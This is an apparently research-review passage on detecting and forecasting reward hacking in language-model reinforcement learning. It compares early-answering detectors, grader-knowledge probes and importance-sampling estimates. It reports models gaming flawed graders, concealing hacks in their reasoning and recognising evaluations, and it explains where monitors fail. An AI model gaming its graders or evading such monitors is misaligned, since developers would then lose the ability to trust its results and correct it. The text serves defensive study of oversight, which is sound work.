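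Agreement and accuracy rose together until accuracy collapsed, and nothing in the reward curve indicated beforehand which way accuracy would go. The agreement reward and the average KL divergence from the original model both jumped at about the same time as the collapse. After that, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. The two signals therefore showed the failure clearly but gave essentially no advance warning.

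High agreement can also be harmless. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a single exam, the reward quickly approached its maximum and the model gave nearly identical answers every time. Accuracy did not collapse, so an alarm based only on the level of agreement would have been false. They suggest that once the model's answers to so few problems are consistent, it gets no further signal to change.

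Measuring accuracy on a small labelled sample did work. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to stop training close to the peak. Training also stayed stable when the labels came from the original model and were never updated. This may be why the majority-vote reward of Shao and colleagues worked so well, since they also fixed the labels in advance.

### Where later experiments saw the curves part

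Later work found similar failures with other ways of rewarding confidence. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), all three self-rewarding methods used for comparison collapsed on two sets of maths problems. Rewards based on low entropy or majority vote quickly reached their maximum, while rewards for correct answers rose slowly and smoothly. A very fast rise might be a warning sign, but there was also a very fast rise on the exam of 30 problems, without a collapse.

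*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a detailed example of such a failure. By step 846 of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B earned the full reward by answering "0" to unrelated questions. In one case, its reasoning correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but its final answer was still 0. Anyone who reads both the reasoning and the answer can see that they disagree, without needing labels. Counting how many different final answers the model gives to unrelated problems should reveal the same failure with even less effort.

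There is a reason why only the final answer may change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that the KL penalty in GRPO adds up over tokens, with each token costing

φ(r) = r − log r − 1

where r is the original model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the trained model makes a token ten times as likely, r is 0.1 and the cost is 1.4. Changing the 3 tokens of an answer this much costs 4.2, while changing 300 tokens of reasoning costs about 420. The reward depends only on the answer, so changing just the answer is by far the cheapest way to earn it.

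The average divergence that Shafayat and colleagues tracked rose sharply because the whole text had changed. If the answer alone changed, the same average over 303 tokens would be 0.014, and monitoring could easily miss the collapse. Measuring divergence on the answer separately would avoid this.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes in reviewing this research that it is still unclear when training without labels works. For now, self-reported confidence is a poor monitor of training that rewards confidence, because such training can raise the reported confidence without making the model more accurate.

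### Reward models

A similar divergence occurs in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where the proxy reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Training a language model too hard against the reward model can raise the language model's score while the quality of its responses falls. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the problem gets worse as the language model's output drifts from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward.

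Models with similar reward-model scores can differ in true reward, even when their KL penalties should in theory have the same effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared ordinary training with a version that periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model. In theory, k resets should produce the same final model as dividing the penalty strength by k. In the experiment, the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, so a developer who saw only the reward-model scores would have had no reason to choose the better model.

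## Does settling on an answer too early show that a model took a shortcut?

A leaked answer can make a model confident before its written reasoning supports that answer. So if an answer is available unusually early, the model may have taken a shortcut, even if the reasoning looks normal.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Three recent detectors build on *early answering*, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023 to test whether models depend on their written reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

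1. Let the model write its full chain of thought and its final answer.
2. Cut the chain of thought at several points, for example after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the text.
3. After each cut, add the marker that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Measure how often the forced answers match a target, and plot this against the share of the text that remains.

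Suppose one response has match rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 at the five cuts. They average 0.52, and the answer emerges gradually. A second response has rates of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.96, so its answer was available almost from the start. This average approximates the area under the plotted curve, which is a different area from AUROC. Another summary is the point where the curve first reaches a threshold, such as 0.8. The first response reaches it 80% of the way through, and the second 20% of the way through.

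The detectors differ mainly in their target:

| Detector | What it measures at each cut | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Whether the forced answer earns the proxy reward | The grader used in training |
| Self-commitment latency | Whether it matches the model's own final answer | Repeated samples |
| CONFLENS | How concentrated the model's probabilities are where the answer begins | Token probabilities |

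The shortcuts a detector can find depend on whether it scores a model's forced answers with the grader or compares them with the model's final answer. Suppose a flawed grader accepts any negative number, and the forced answers are −3, −12 and −7. Each earns the full reward, so TRACE gives the response a high score. But the answers differ, so a detector that compares them with the final answer would classify the model as undecided.

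### Measuring when the reward becomes available

In TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sample five forced answers at each cut for maths and take the share that earn the reward. For programming, they force one answer and take the share of tests it passes. They classify a response as a hack if its average over all cuts is higher than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested TRACE on leaked answers and on flawed graders. One grader accepted negative numbers in maths, and another accepted any program containing the word "else". In one set of tests, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on prompts that all leaked the answer, then collected its responses to prompts with and without leaks. TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 on maths, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model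 scored under 0.1. When only part of the maths training data had a flaw, TRACE's F1 rose above 0.8 soon after hacking began.

One response shows why reading the reasoning can miss a shortcut. The task was to find how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the leaked answer, 0, appeared as the problem number. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0. A reader could mistake this for an ordinary correction. In another case, the model worked out 22 and submitted −22 to satisfy the flawed grader. TRACE catches this kind of hack because the forced answers are negative too, but a simple check that the submitted answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning would also catch it.

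The F1 near 1.0 probably overstates how well TRACE would work as a warning. The honest group included responses to prompts without a leak, so a detector could do well just by recognising which prompts contained one. The maths evaluation also left out the start of hacking, because it began only once the hacking model was earning more reward than an honestly trained one.

Wang, Pham and colleagues removed both advantages when they compared TRACE with their gradient method. They counted a response as honest only if the model still answered correctly when given a wrong hint, and they tested earlier checkpoints. TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53 on maths in the early steps, and about 0.6 on programming and on multiple-choice logic puzzles. Since both conditions changed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

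They also used TRACE to choose responses for further training. On maths, accuracy without the leak rose to 35.0%, which was higher than with a random choice of correct responses but lower than with the gradient method. On programming, accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.4%, about the same as with a random choice. Of the maths responses that TRACE selected, 71% passed the counterfactual test, compared with 88% for the gradient method.

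Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to find an unknown flaw by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model to compare them. The language model correctly identified the leaked problem IDs. But they had told it in the prompt that hacked cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find flaws nobody has thought of.

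During training, the average TRACE score rose sharply when the model started to hack and stayed flat in a model trained without the flaw. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the original model changed similarly in both. TRACE therefore detects a difference that those simpler measures miss, but it reacts to hacking that is already happening. The experiments did not measure any lead time.

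### Using the model's own answer as the target

A developer may not have a grader for every task, so *Self-Commitment Latency* compares forced answers with the model's own final answer instead of grading them. A small Qwen2.5 model solved 50 grade-school maths problems twice, once normally and once with an added line that gave the answer as a hint. The researchers sampled five forced answers every 30 tokens and recorded the first point where at least four of the five matched the final answer.

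The median latency was 73% of the way through the text for normal prompts and 3% for prompts with a hint. The average mismatch over the whole curve was a slightly better detector than latency, with an AUROC of 0.904 compared with 0.878. Changing the threshold made almost no difference. A measure of reversals, in which forced answers move away from the final answer before returning to it, was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.520. The researchers had originally expected honest reasoning to show such reversals.

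Correctness can't explain the result. Wrong answers also tend to settle late, but among the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, the latency's AUROC rose to 0.931.

But the experiment reveals little about shortcuts. The model solved 40 problems without the hint and 46 with it, so the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one only six times. The counterfactual test would label only those six responses as shortcuts. The AUROC of 0.931 comes entirely from problems the model could solve without help.

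The model may still have copied the hint on those problems, or it may have solved them properly and only read out the hint when forced to answer early. Early answering can't separate these cases, because the hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is cut short. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In its experiments, models given a finished chain of thought tended to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps. A wrong hint would be a better test, since only a model that relies on the hint should still give the hinted number after completing its reasoning.

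The measure also misses failed attempts to use a hint. In the four hinted responses with a wrong final answer, the median latency was 100% of the text, higher than in a typical honest response. This matters less for reward hacking, because a failed attempt usually gets no reward, so training does not reinforce it.

### Using entropy instead of a target

CONFLENS, a general framework from Zhang and colleagues, measures a model's confidence after each reasoning step and summarises it as the area under the resulting curve. They prefer to measure confidence as the negative entropy of the model's next-token probabilities immediately after the tag that opens the answer. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, a grader or repeated sampling.

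Its main weakness is that it uses only one token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the first token of 115,200 is just "1", and the model can be certain of that before it has worked out the rest. The first token of a programming answer may be a quotation mark or a bracket, which reveals even less. All the detectors do worse on programming, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its longer answers.

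They compared five measures of confidence in three situations. In the first, the prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. In the second, the model has learned through reinforcement learning to use answers hidden in the prompt. In the third, it has learned the same way to exploit a biased grader, which accepts any multiple of 5 in maths and any answer containing a 2 in programming. The programming task is to work out what short programs do. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B.

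| Measure of confidence | Maths: open hint | Maths: hidden hint | Maths: biased grader | Code: open hint | Code: hidden hint | Code: biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.307 |
| Agreement between eight samples | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.743 |
| Probability of passing, as judged by the model | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.135 | 0.261 | 0.572 |
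| Confidence stated as a number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| Negative entropy of the next token | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

Entropy was the best measure in four of the six columns, and only entropy and agreement stayed above 0.6 in all six. Another table in the same paper lists 0.928 instead of 0.904 for the biased maths grader, with no explanation for the difference.

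### Why some measures rank cases backwards

The likelihood of the correct answer gave both the best and the worst results in the table. When a model hacks, it settles on a wrong answer that the biased grader accepts, and the correct answer remains unlikely. In honest responses, the correct answer becomes more likely as the reasoning progresses. The detector therefore ranks most honest responses as more suspicious than most hacks.

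Flagging low likelihoods instead of high ones would raise the detector's score on the biased grader from 0.100 to 0.900, but it would lower the score on the hidden hint from 0.947 to 0.053. To choose which to flag, a developer would need to know whether the shortcut leads to correct answers, which is hard when nobody has identified the shortcut.

The model's self-reported confidence did worse than guessing in eight of twelve cases. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as *sandbagging*, or deliberately reporting less confidence when taking a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the reports are fairly accurate. The prompts ask whether the partial reasoning is sound and likely to lead to a correct answer. With either kind of hint, a case counts as a shortcut only if the model fails without the hint, so its reasoning is probably worse than in honest cases. The printed prompt for the numerical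 rating also includes only the partial reasoning, not the problem, so the model may not see the hint when it gives the rating.

The labels that mark responses as shortcuts may be unreliable too. In one example, the model had to work out how many of 93 students took only a maths class. With the answer leaked, its working was correct and it answered 39. Without the leak, it again worked out 39, but then switched to 28, saying that this better fitted the typical options for such problems. The first response counts as a shortcut because the model failed without the hint, even though it could evidently do the calculation. Training on leaked answers may have taught it to look for a hint even when there was none.

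Zhang and colleagues also compared the entropy score with TRACE on three small models. TRACE had the higher AUROC for hidden hints in maths on all three, while entropy did better in all nine comparisons on programming. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, the paper's figures for TRACE match those for agreement between samples to three decimal places in all three situations. The two methods have different targets, so their results would probably differ at least slightly, and the matching figures may come from a single set of measurements.

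Both detectors were less accurate when the model had only begun to exploit the hidden hint, and became more accurate as the model came to rely on it. This is a drawback for early warning, and it fits the low early scores for TRACE that Wang, Pham and colleagues found.

Once a detector has flagged a response, developers can pass the warning to a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested two leading reward models and found that they often favoured shortcut responses with convincing reasoning. Telling the reward models that a response was probably inconsistent with the internal decision-making of the model that wrote it increased the share of accepted responses that were honest. A numerical probability helped less than the plain statement.

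### Do honest models settle late?

These methods assume that a model needs most of its reasoning when it isn't taking a shortcut. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,880 correct responses from four reasoning models, with no planted hints. It counted as redundant everything after the first point at which the model gave the correct answer when forced to answer.

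On average, 61% to 93% of the reasoning steps were redundant, depending on the combination of model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the median response needed only its first step. If forced answers are correct from 9% of the way through the text onwards, the area under the curve is about 0.91, close to the 0.96 in the earlier example where the answer was available almost from the start.

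These figures may exaggerate how early the models settled, because a single correct forced answer counted as settling even if later ones were wrong. Some models may also have memorized answers to these well-known problems. However, a different model, GPT-4o mini, could also give the correct answer from the partial reasoning, with 31–60% of the steps still to come. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but it still ranged from 46% to 85% at the most difficult level.

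How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the type of question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used forced answers and probes to follow two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, through multiple-choice questions. On a broad test of knowledge, the final answer was often readable from the start. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. A detector that treated this pattern as a shortcut would have flagged 41% of the responses, although nobody had planted one.

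On difficult graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of forced answers and probes started near chance and improved gradually. The written reasoning indicated the answer at about the same rate, especially for DeepSeek-R1. A very early answer to such a question would be more surprising and therefore better evidence of a shortcut.

On the knowledge test, probes could generally read the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. As models improve, they may therefore trigger more false alarms on the same questions. A threshold that works for a three-billion-parameter model, the size used in most of these experiments, may be useless for a much larger one.

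Whether early commitment shows a shortcut also depends on the task. Remembering the answer is the intended way to say what a historical term means, but it is a shortcut on a maths benchmark meant to test problem solving. The curve is high and flat in both cases. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls any answer that a model has determined before its chain of thought a *pre-committed answer*, a term that is rightly neutral about where the answer came from.

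Other studies confirm that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that this was the most common mismatch between internal commitment and written answers across nine models and seven benchmarks. But in *The Last Word Often Wins*, fewer than 5% of the responses that ended correctly already had the right answer after the first step. So the false-alarm rate has to be measured separately for each model and type of problem.

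### An early answer may not be the final one

A model can appear to have settled on an answer and then change it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) studied this in order to save computation by stopping models once they had finished the useful part of their reasoning. Across five models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer.

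One existing method stops a model's reasoning when consecutive forced answers agree. On 500 competition maths problems, this reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 94.4% to 57.0%. Many of the early answers that looked stable must have been wrong, and the model would have corrected them if it had continued. An entropy-based detector could mistake this temporary certainty for a shortcut, because it doesn't check whether the early answer matches the final one. Self-commitment latency does check this, so combining the two might remove some false alarms.

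Min and colleagues had more success when they also checked whether the reasoning was still producing new content. They trained a small model to recognise steps that repeat the previous one, and stopped the reasoning only when it was repeating itself and the forced answers were confident and consistent. This used 26.2% fewer tokens while preserving average accuracy. The check might also help detect shortcuts, since confidence means something different when a model is still exploring than when it is repeating itself, but they did not test it for that purpose.

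### Shortcuts that leave no early answer

Testing for early answers requires a chain of thought that can be cut short. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the grader that accepted any program containing "else", the model stopped writing a chain of thought. They left this model out of the comparison because neither TRACE nor the text monitor could assess it. The missing reasoning would be easy to notice, but the published scores exclude one of the simplest ways to hack.

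Using a shortcut can also require calculation. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The models took longer to learn to use hints that needed more steps, but they eventually earned nearly the full reward with every type of hint. The 72-billion-parameter text monitor caught these complicated hints more often than direct ones, because the model had to write out the calculation. The researchers did not report how TRACE performed on these hints. Its score would probably fall if the answer became available only after the calculation.

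Software agents may have the same problem on a larger scale. The agent that found an official fix in Django's version history had to search for it first. If someone had forced it to submit its code before the search, it would probably have failed, and its curve would have looked like that of an agent that wrote the fix itself. In such cases, a record of the agent's actions is likely to be more useful than how early it could answer. For complex hacks, Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest asking the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of demanding an immediate answer, but they have not tested this.

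### Setting the threshold

All these detectors produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. TRACE uses the starting model's average, which requires no examples of hacking but depends on the starting model being honest. Suppose honest responses score 0.52 and copied ones 0.96. If the starting model already copies in 30% of cases, its average is 0.65 instead of 0.52, and a hack that scores 0.6 would go undetected. This could easily happen with an open hint, which the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment sometimes followed without any special training.

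Even if the starting model is honest, some of its responses will score above its average. The threshold therefore works only if honest responses tend to score lower later in training. In the TRACE experiments, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat with one training algorithm and fell with another. This is encouraging, but the models were small and were trained on hard problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

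Longer training could have the opposite effect. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, not the length of the reasoning, no finite average length is optimal in their model. An honest model may then learn to add more and more text after it has solved the problem, which raises the share of the text in which the answer is available. Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest measuring how much the score rises on clean problems during training, then adjusting the threshold. To do that, a developer needs problems known to be free of shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues also need labelled shortcut cases, which they used to choose the thresholds for their F1 scores.

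The signal would be more specific if it accounted for each problem's difficulty. Having the answer after one sentence is more suspicious when the model could rarely solve the problem before training than when the problem is easy. TRACE partly accounts for difficulty by training on hard problems and using the starting model's successful responses as the baseline, but it applies the same threshold to every problem.

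### Computing cost

A detector's running time depends on how many answers it has to generate. For a 600-token response, computing self-commitment latency with a cut every 30 tokens and five samples per cut requires about 100 forced answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE took 3.8 seconds per maths problem. The entropy score took 0.35 seconds because it needs only one set of probabilities at each step. Both are much faster than gradient fingerprints, which take minutes per response.

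For occasional audits, any of these amounts of compute may be acceptable. Reinforcement learning produces several responses to each of thousands of problems, so a detector that runs throughout training has to use little compute or check only a sample. *Self-Commitment Latency* suggests testing a few early cuts first and adding later ones only if the result is unclear. This would save the most compute on responses where the answer is available immediately, but many of those will come from models solving easy problems without a shortcut.

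## Can what a model knows about its grader predict reward hacking?

Most of the detectors so far respond to hacking that has already begun. An earlier warning would have to come from something that changes before the model's answers do. One candidate is the model's understanding of its grader. A model might be able to tell that a flawed test would pass a wrong program, yet submit such programs very rarely. Beigi and colleagues propose that this mismatch between knowledge and behaviour comes before reward hacking. They call the underlying ability *PRIME*, from the initials of their paper's title.

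### Three abilities, measured in three ways

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model specialised in programming, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They had planted three flaws in the test system, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. The model saw only the problem statement. A complete set of tests, not used in training, gave the true reward.

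PRIME has three components:

- *judging correctness*: assessing whether a solution does the task
- *predicting acceptance*: assessing whether a limited grader would pass it
- *identifying the flaw*: explaining how a wrong solution could pass

The researchers measured each component in three ways. First, two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the chain of thought from training and scored it from 0 to 5 on each component. Second, the researchers showed the model a problem with a finished solution and asked it one question per component, and the same two judges scored its answers. They used the same problems and solutions throughout training, so a change in these scores reflects a change in the model. Third, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered. For each component, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from the average for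 high-scoring answers. This gives a direction in activation space, and they scored new activations by how far they lie along it.

Asking directly revealed more than reading the chain of thought, which lacked about a third of the flaw identification found in the answers. Other experiments found similar gaps. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a model described its hacks in its reasoning as ways of preventing reward hacking, but recognised them as hacks when asked. In a second setting, the rate at which the reasoning concealed hacks was about 30% for two Qwen models and nearly 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

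However, the questions in the PRIME experiment are leading. The acceptance question describes the grader as "limited" and gives an incomplete set of tests as an example. The flaw question asks how the solution could pass despite being wrong. A high score therefore shows that the model can find a flaw when someone suggests there is one, but not that it thinks about the grader while solving problems.

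More capable models may not answer direct questions straightforwardly either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Later versions reasoned more about what the evaluation might be testing, and some recognised the test and deliberately answered against the grader's stated preference. A fall in a score based on direct questions could mean that the model has become better at recognising them.

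### The order of events

All three components appeared before sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. The table shows the approximate training step at which each crossed its threshold.

| Event | In activations | In answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | 43 | 47 |
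| Identifying the flaw | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | 164 |

The activations seem to give slightly earlier warnings, but a difference of four to seven steps is weak evidence. The researchers calculated the directions from answers at step 200, and the two kinds of score have different scales, so the crossing points depend on where the thresholds are set.

The first onset, "judging correctness" at step 27, also can't mean that the model knew which solutions were hacks. The judges gave high marks for a clear and well-supported verdict, but they had no test results and did not check whether the verdict was right. At step 40, after this onset, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the solution was wrong. Identifying the flaw, at step 103, is much closer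 to the knowledge that the theory requires.

Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, which is some evidence that this knowledge affects behaviour. Accuracy on programming problems without a grader barely changed, falling from 0.61 to 0.59. But the intervention also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions seem to affect how the model satisfies a grader in general, including by hacking.

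### The combined score

To make a forecast, Beigi and colleagues combine the components into one number. They take a fixed set D of solutions that pass the flawed tests and fail the complete ones, and calculate

Φ = (1/|D|) Σ 1[C ≥ 4 and P ≥ 4 and E ≥ 4]

where C, P and E are the judges' scores for the three answers about a solution. The bracket counts as 1 if all three scores are at least 4, and as 0 otherwise. If D contains 200 solutions and the model gets high marks on all three questions for 70 of them, Φ is 0.35. This is stricter than the separate onsets, because a model that confidently calls a hack correct is unlikely to score well on explaining why it fails.

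The average score across runs reached 0.35 near step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began. When the score was about 0.55, sustained hacking began within about 20 steps, while at 0.15 it was more than 60 steps away.

A score that rises before hacking does is only useful if it adds something to the current hacking rate. The researchers therefore sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the hacking rate 20 steps later:

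| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The top right cell is the most important result in the paper. Models that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score reached a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for models that already hacked at least 15% of the time but had a low score. Predictions based only on current behaviour would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

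The comparison does not control for the training step. Both the score and the hacking rate rise with time, so quiet checkpoints with a high score are probably later than quiet checkpoints with a low one. If hacking always took off around step 150, the step number alone would separate them. Monin included this control in the coloured-pixel experiment, where the step number was useless, but it could be useful here. The score may still add something, because hacking on the average curve was already well above 5% twenty steps before it reached 37%, so the models in the top right cell took off faster than average. But the 200 checkpoints are split among nine cells, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

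The 40 steps also depend on two thresholds, 0.35 for the score and 25% for hacking. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, meaning they did not set it in advance as an alarm, and report that nearby values give the same order. A developer would want to know about hacking long before it reached 25%.

To build the set D, someone must already have examples of hacks and complete tests that expose them. Those tests could also run during training. Their pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. True reward therefore began to fall before the score reached 0.35, although the fall may have taken some time to become obvious. The score's practical advantage is that it needs complete tests only for a fixed set of problems.

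A threshold from one model may not suit another. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached a score of 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, compared with 0.78 and 65% for the version with 14 billion. This fits the theory, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, and hacked only 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training suppressed some of the hacking. A much stronger model could presumably give good answers to all three questions before any training on the flawed grader, so its score could not rise during that training.

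### When the grader changes

At step 180, with hacking at 40% and the score at 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training with different rewards. When they switched to the true reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed grader, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

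Earlier in training, a score above 0.55 meant frequent hacking within about 20 steps. The high score was a false alarm in that sense for all 80 steps, but it correctly showed that the model would hack if it met the same flaws again. The score describes the model, while hacking also requires a grader that rewards it. A developer who has really removed every flaw can ignore the warning, but one who plans to train the model in new environments probably shouldn't.

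Because the score stays high once a model has learned about a set of flaws, it can't serve as a second warning about them. It is also a poor way to check whether a repair has worked, since fixing all three flaws without changing to the true reward left the score at 0.73.

Hacking may have returned quickly because of leftover behaviour rather than remembered knowledge. The model still hacked 3% of the time under the true reward, so the flawed grader had hacks to reinforce immediately. In another branch of the experiment, which used random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, while the rate of hack-like answers remained at 4–7%. Reintroducing the flawed grader at that point could separate the two explanations. If hacking returned just as quickly, that would suggest leftover behaviour was the cause, while a slower return would be good evidence that knowledge plays a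 role.

The score was more useful when only some of the flaws were repaired. In three branches, the researchers repaired two flaws and left the third. Hacking moved to the remaining flaw, and after 60 steps the model exploited it in 49–61% of its answers. The model got better at explaining that flaw 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting it more often. This suggests that an alarm would work better with a separate score for each known flaw.

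### Estimating hacks that are too rare to see

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to forecast reward hacking by estimating its probability while it was still too rare to observe (2026). If a model hacks once in 100,000 attempts, measuring that rate by ordinary sampling takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

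EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used programming problems with 26 kinds of planted flaw, and each problem included a hint about its flaw. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. They chose fine-tuning because reinforcement learning had produced less hacking than expected, and because fine-tuning took less compute and was more predictable.

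The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the *donor*, on exploits with no reasoning text.
2. Have the donor solve problems with reasoning. Its reasoning usually announces an intention to exploit the grader, but it still resembles the original model's style, because the fine-tuning did not touch the reasoning directly.
3. Give the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, and let it finish the reasoning and the solution.
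4. Count the exploits, and give each one a weight according to how likely the model was to write that opening by itself.

For a set T of problems, the estimated hacking rate is

p̂ = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/m_t) Σ_i E(x_i) · p(y_i | t) / q(y_i | t)

Here y_i is an opening, x_i is the completed answer, and m_t is the number of attempts at problem t. E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise. The donor writes the opening with probability q, and the model under study writes it with probability p. Suppose that q is 0.1 and p is 0.00001 for one opening, so each exploit that follows it has a weight of p/q = 0.0001. In 1,000 attempts at a problem, about 100 start with this opening. If half of those are exploits, they add 50 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.000005 to the estimate, or one in 200,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 attempts to produce one such exploit.

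The estimate is right on average if the donor can write every opening the model can. In practice it is almost always too low, because a small sample contains only the openings the donor favours and misses any of the model's real hacks that start another way. The table compares the estimates with rates the researchers measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
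| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At checkpoints 1 and 15, the estimates were about 100,000 times too low. They were close only when hacking was frequent enough to measure directly, and even then three of them were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. An estimate of one in a billion would therefore be no reason to consider a training run safe.

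The trend in the estimates predicted hacking better than their level did. For each kind of flaw, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether hacking would ever exceed 10%. With three checkpoints, the slopes ranked all 16 cases perfectly (AUROC 1). The AUROC was 0.82 with openings from a donor in a different model family, 0.52 with openings written by Claude, and 0.45 for the likelihood of sample exploits measured without any reasoning.

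But EleutherAI consider this test too easy. Of the 16 cases, 6 were positive and 10 negative. Only two of the negatives came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from control training on unrelated material. Of the 60 pairs of a positive and a negative case, 48 therefore compare a model that was learning to hack with one that wasn't. Only the other 12 test whether the method can tell which flaws a single model will learn to use, which is what a developer would want to know. Getting all 12 right is encouraging, but they involve only two negative cases.

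### Do the first hacks come from knowledge?

The early estimates failed for an interesting reason. The donor's openings mostly talk about exploiting the grader, and the model's first real exploits mostly did not. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before each exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | Share without any such word | Median position of the first such word, where there was one |
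|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

The first row has only four exploits, but the result in the second is clear enough. The researchers conclude that early exploits look accidental and later ones look deliberate. This seems to contradict PRIME, in which the model understands the flaw before it hacks.

The two studies conflict much less when compared at the same hacking rate. At checkpoint 15, the model hacked in fewer than one in 200 attempts. Onset in PRIME means a hacking rate of one in four, which the fine-tuned model reached between checkpoints 44 and 76. By checkpoint 44, over 80% of its exploits already came with exploit-related reasoning. So in both experiments, signs that the model understood the flaw appeared before hacking became frequent.

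Beigi and colleagues also give an example that fits the accidental account. At step 40, their model submitted a hack and treated it as a correct solution in its reasoning. At step 80, its reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the same trick counted. At step 140, it stated that the solution didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway. This suggests that the model first finds a hack by accident, training reinforces it, the model comes to recognise what the hack does, and hacking then becomes frequent.

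If that is right, the model's knowledge of the grader appears before hacking becomes widespread but after the first hacks, and some of it may result from them. Checking large samples of ordinary answers against complete tests, if such tests exist, would then give an earlier warning than asking the model questions.

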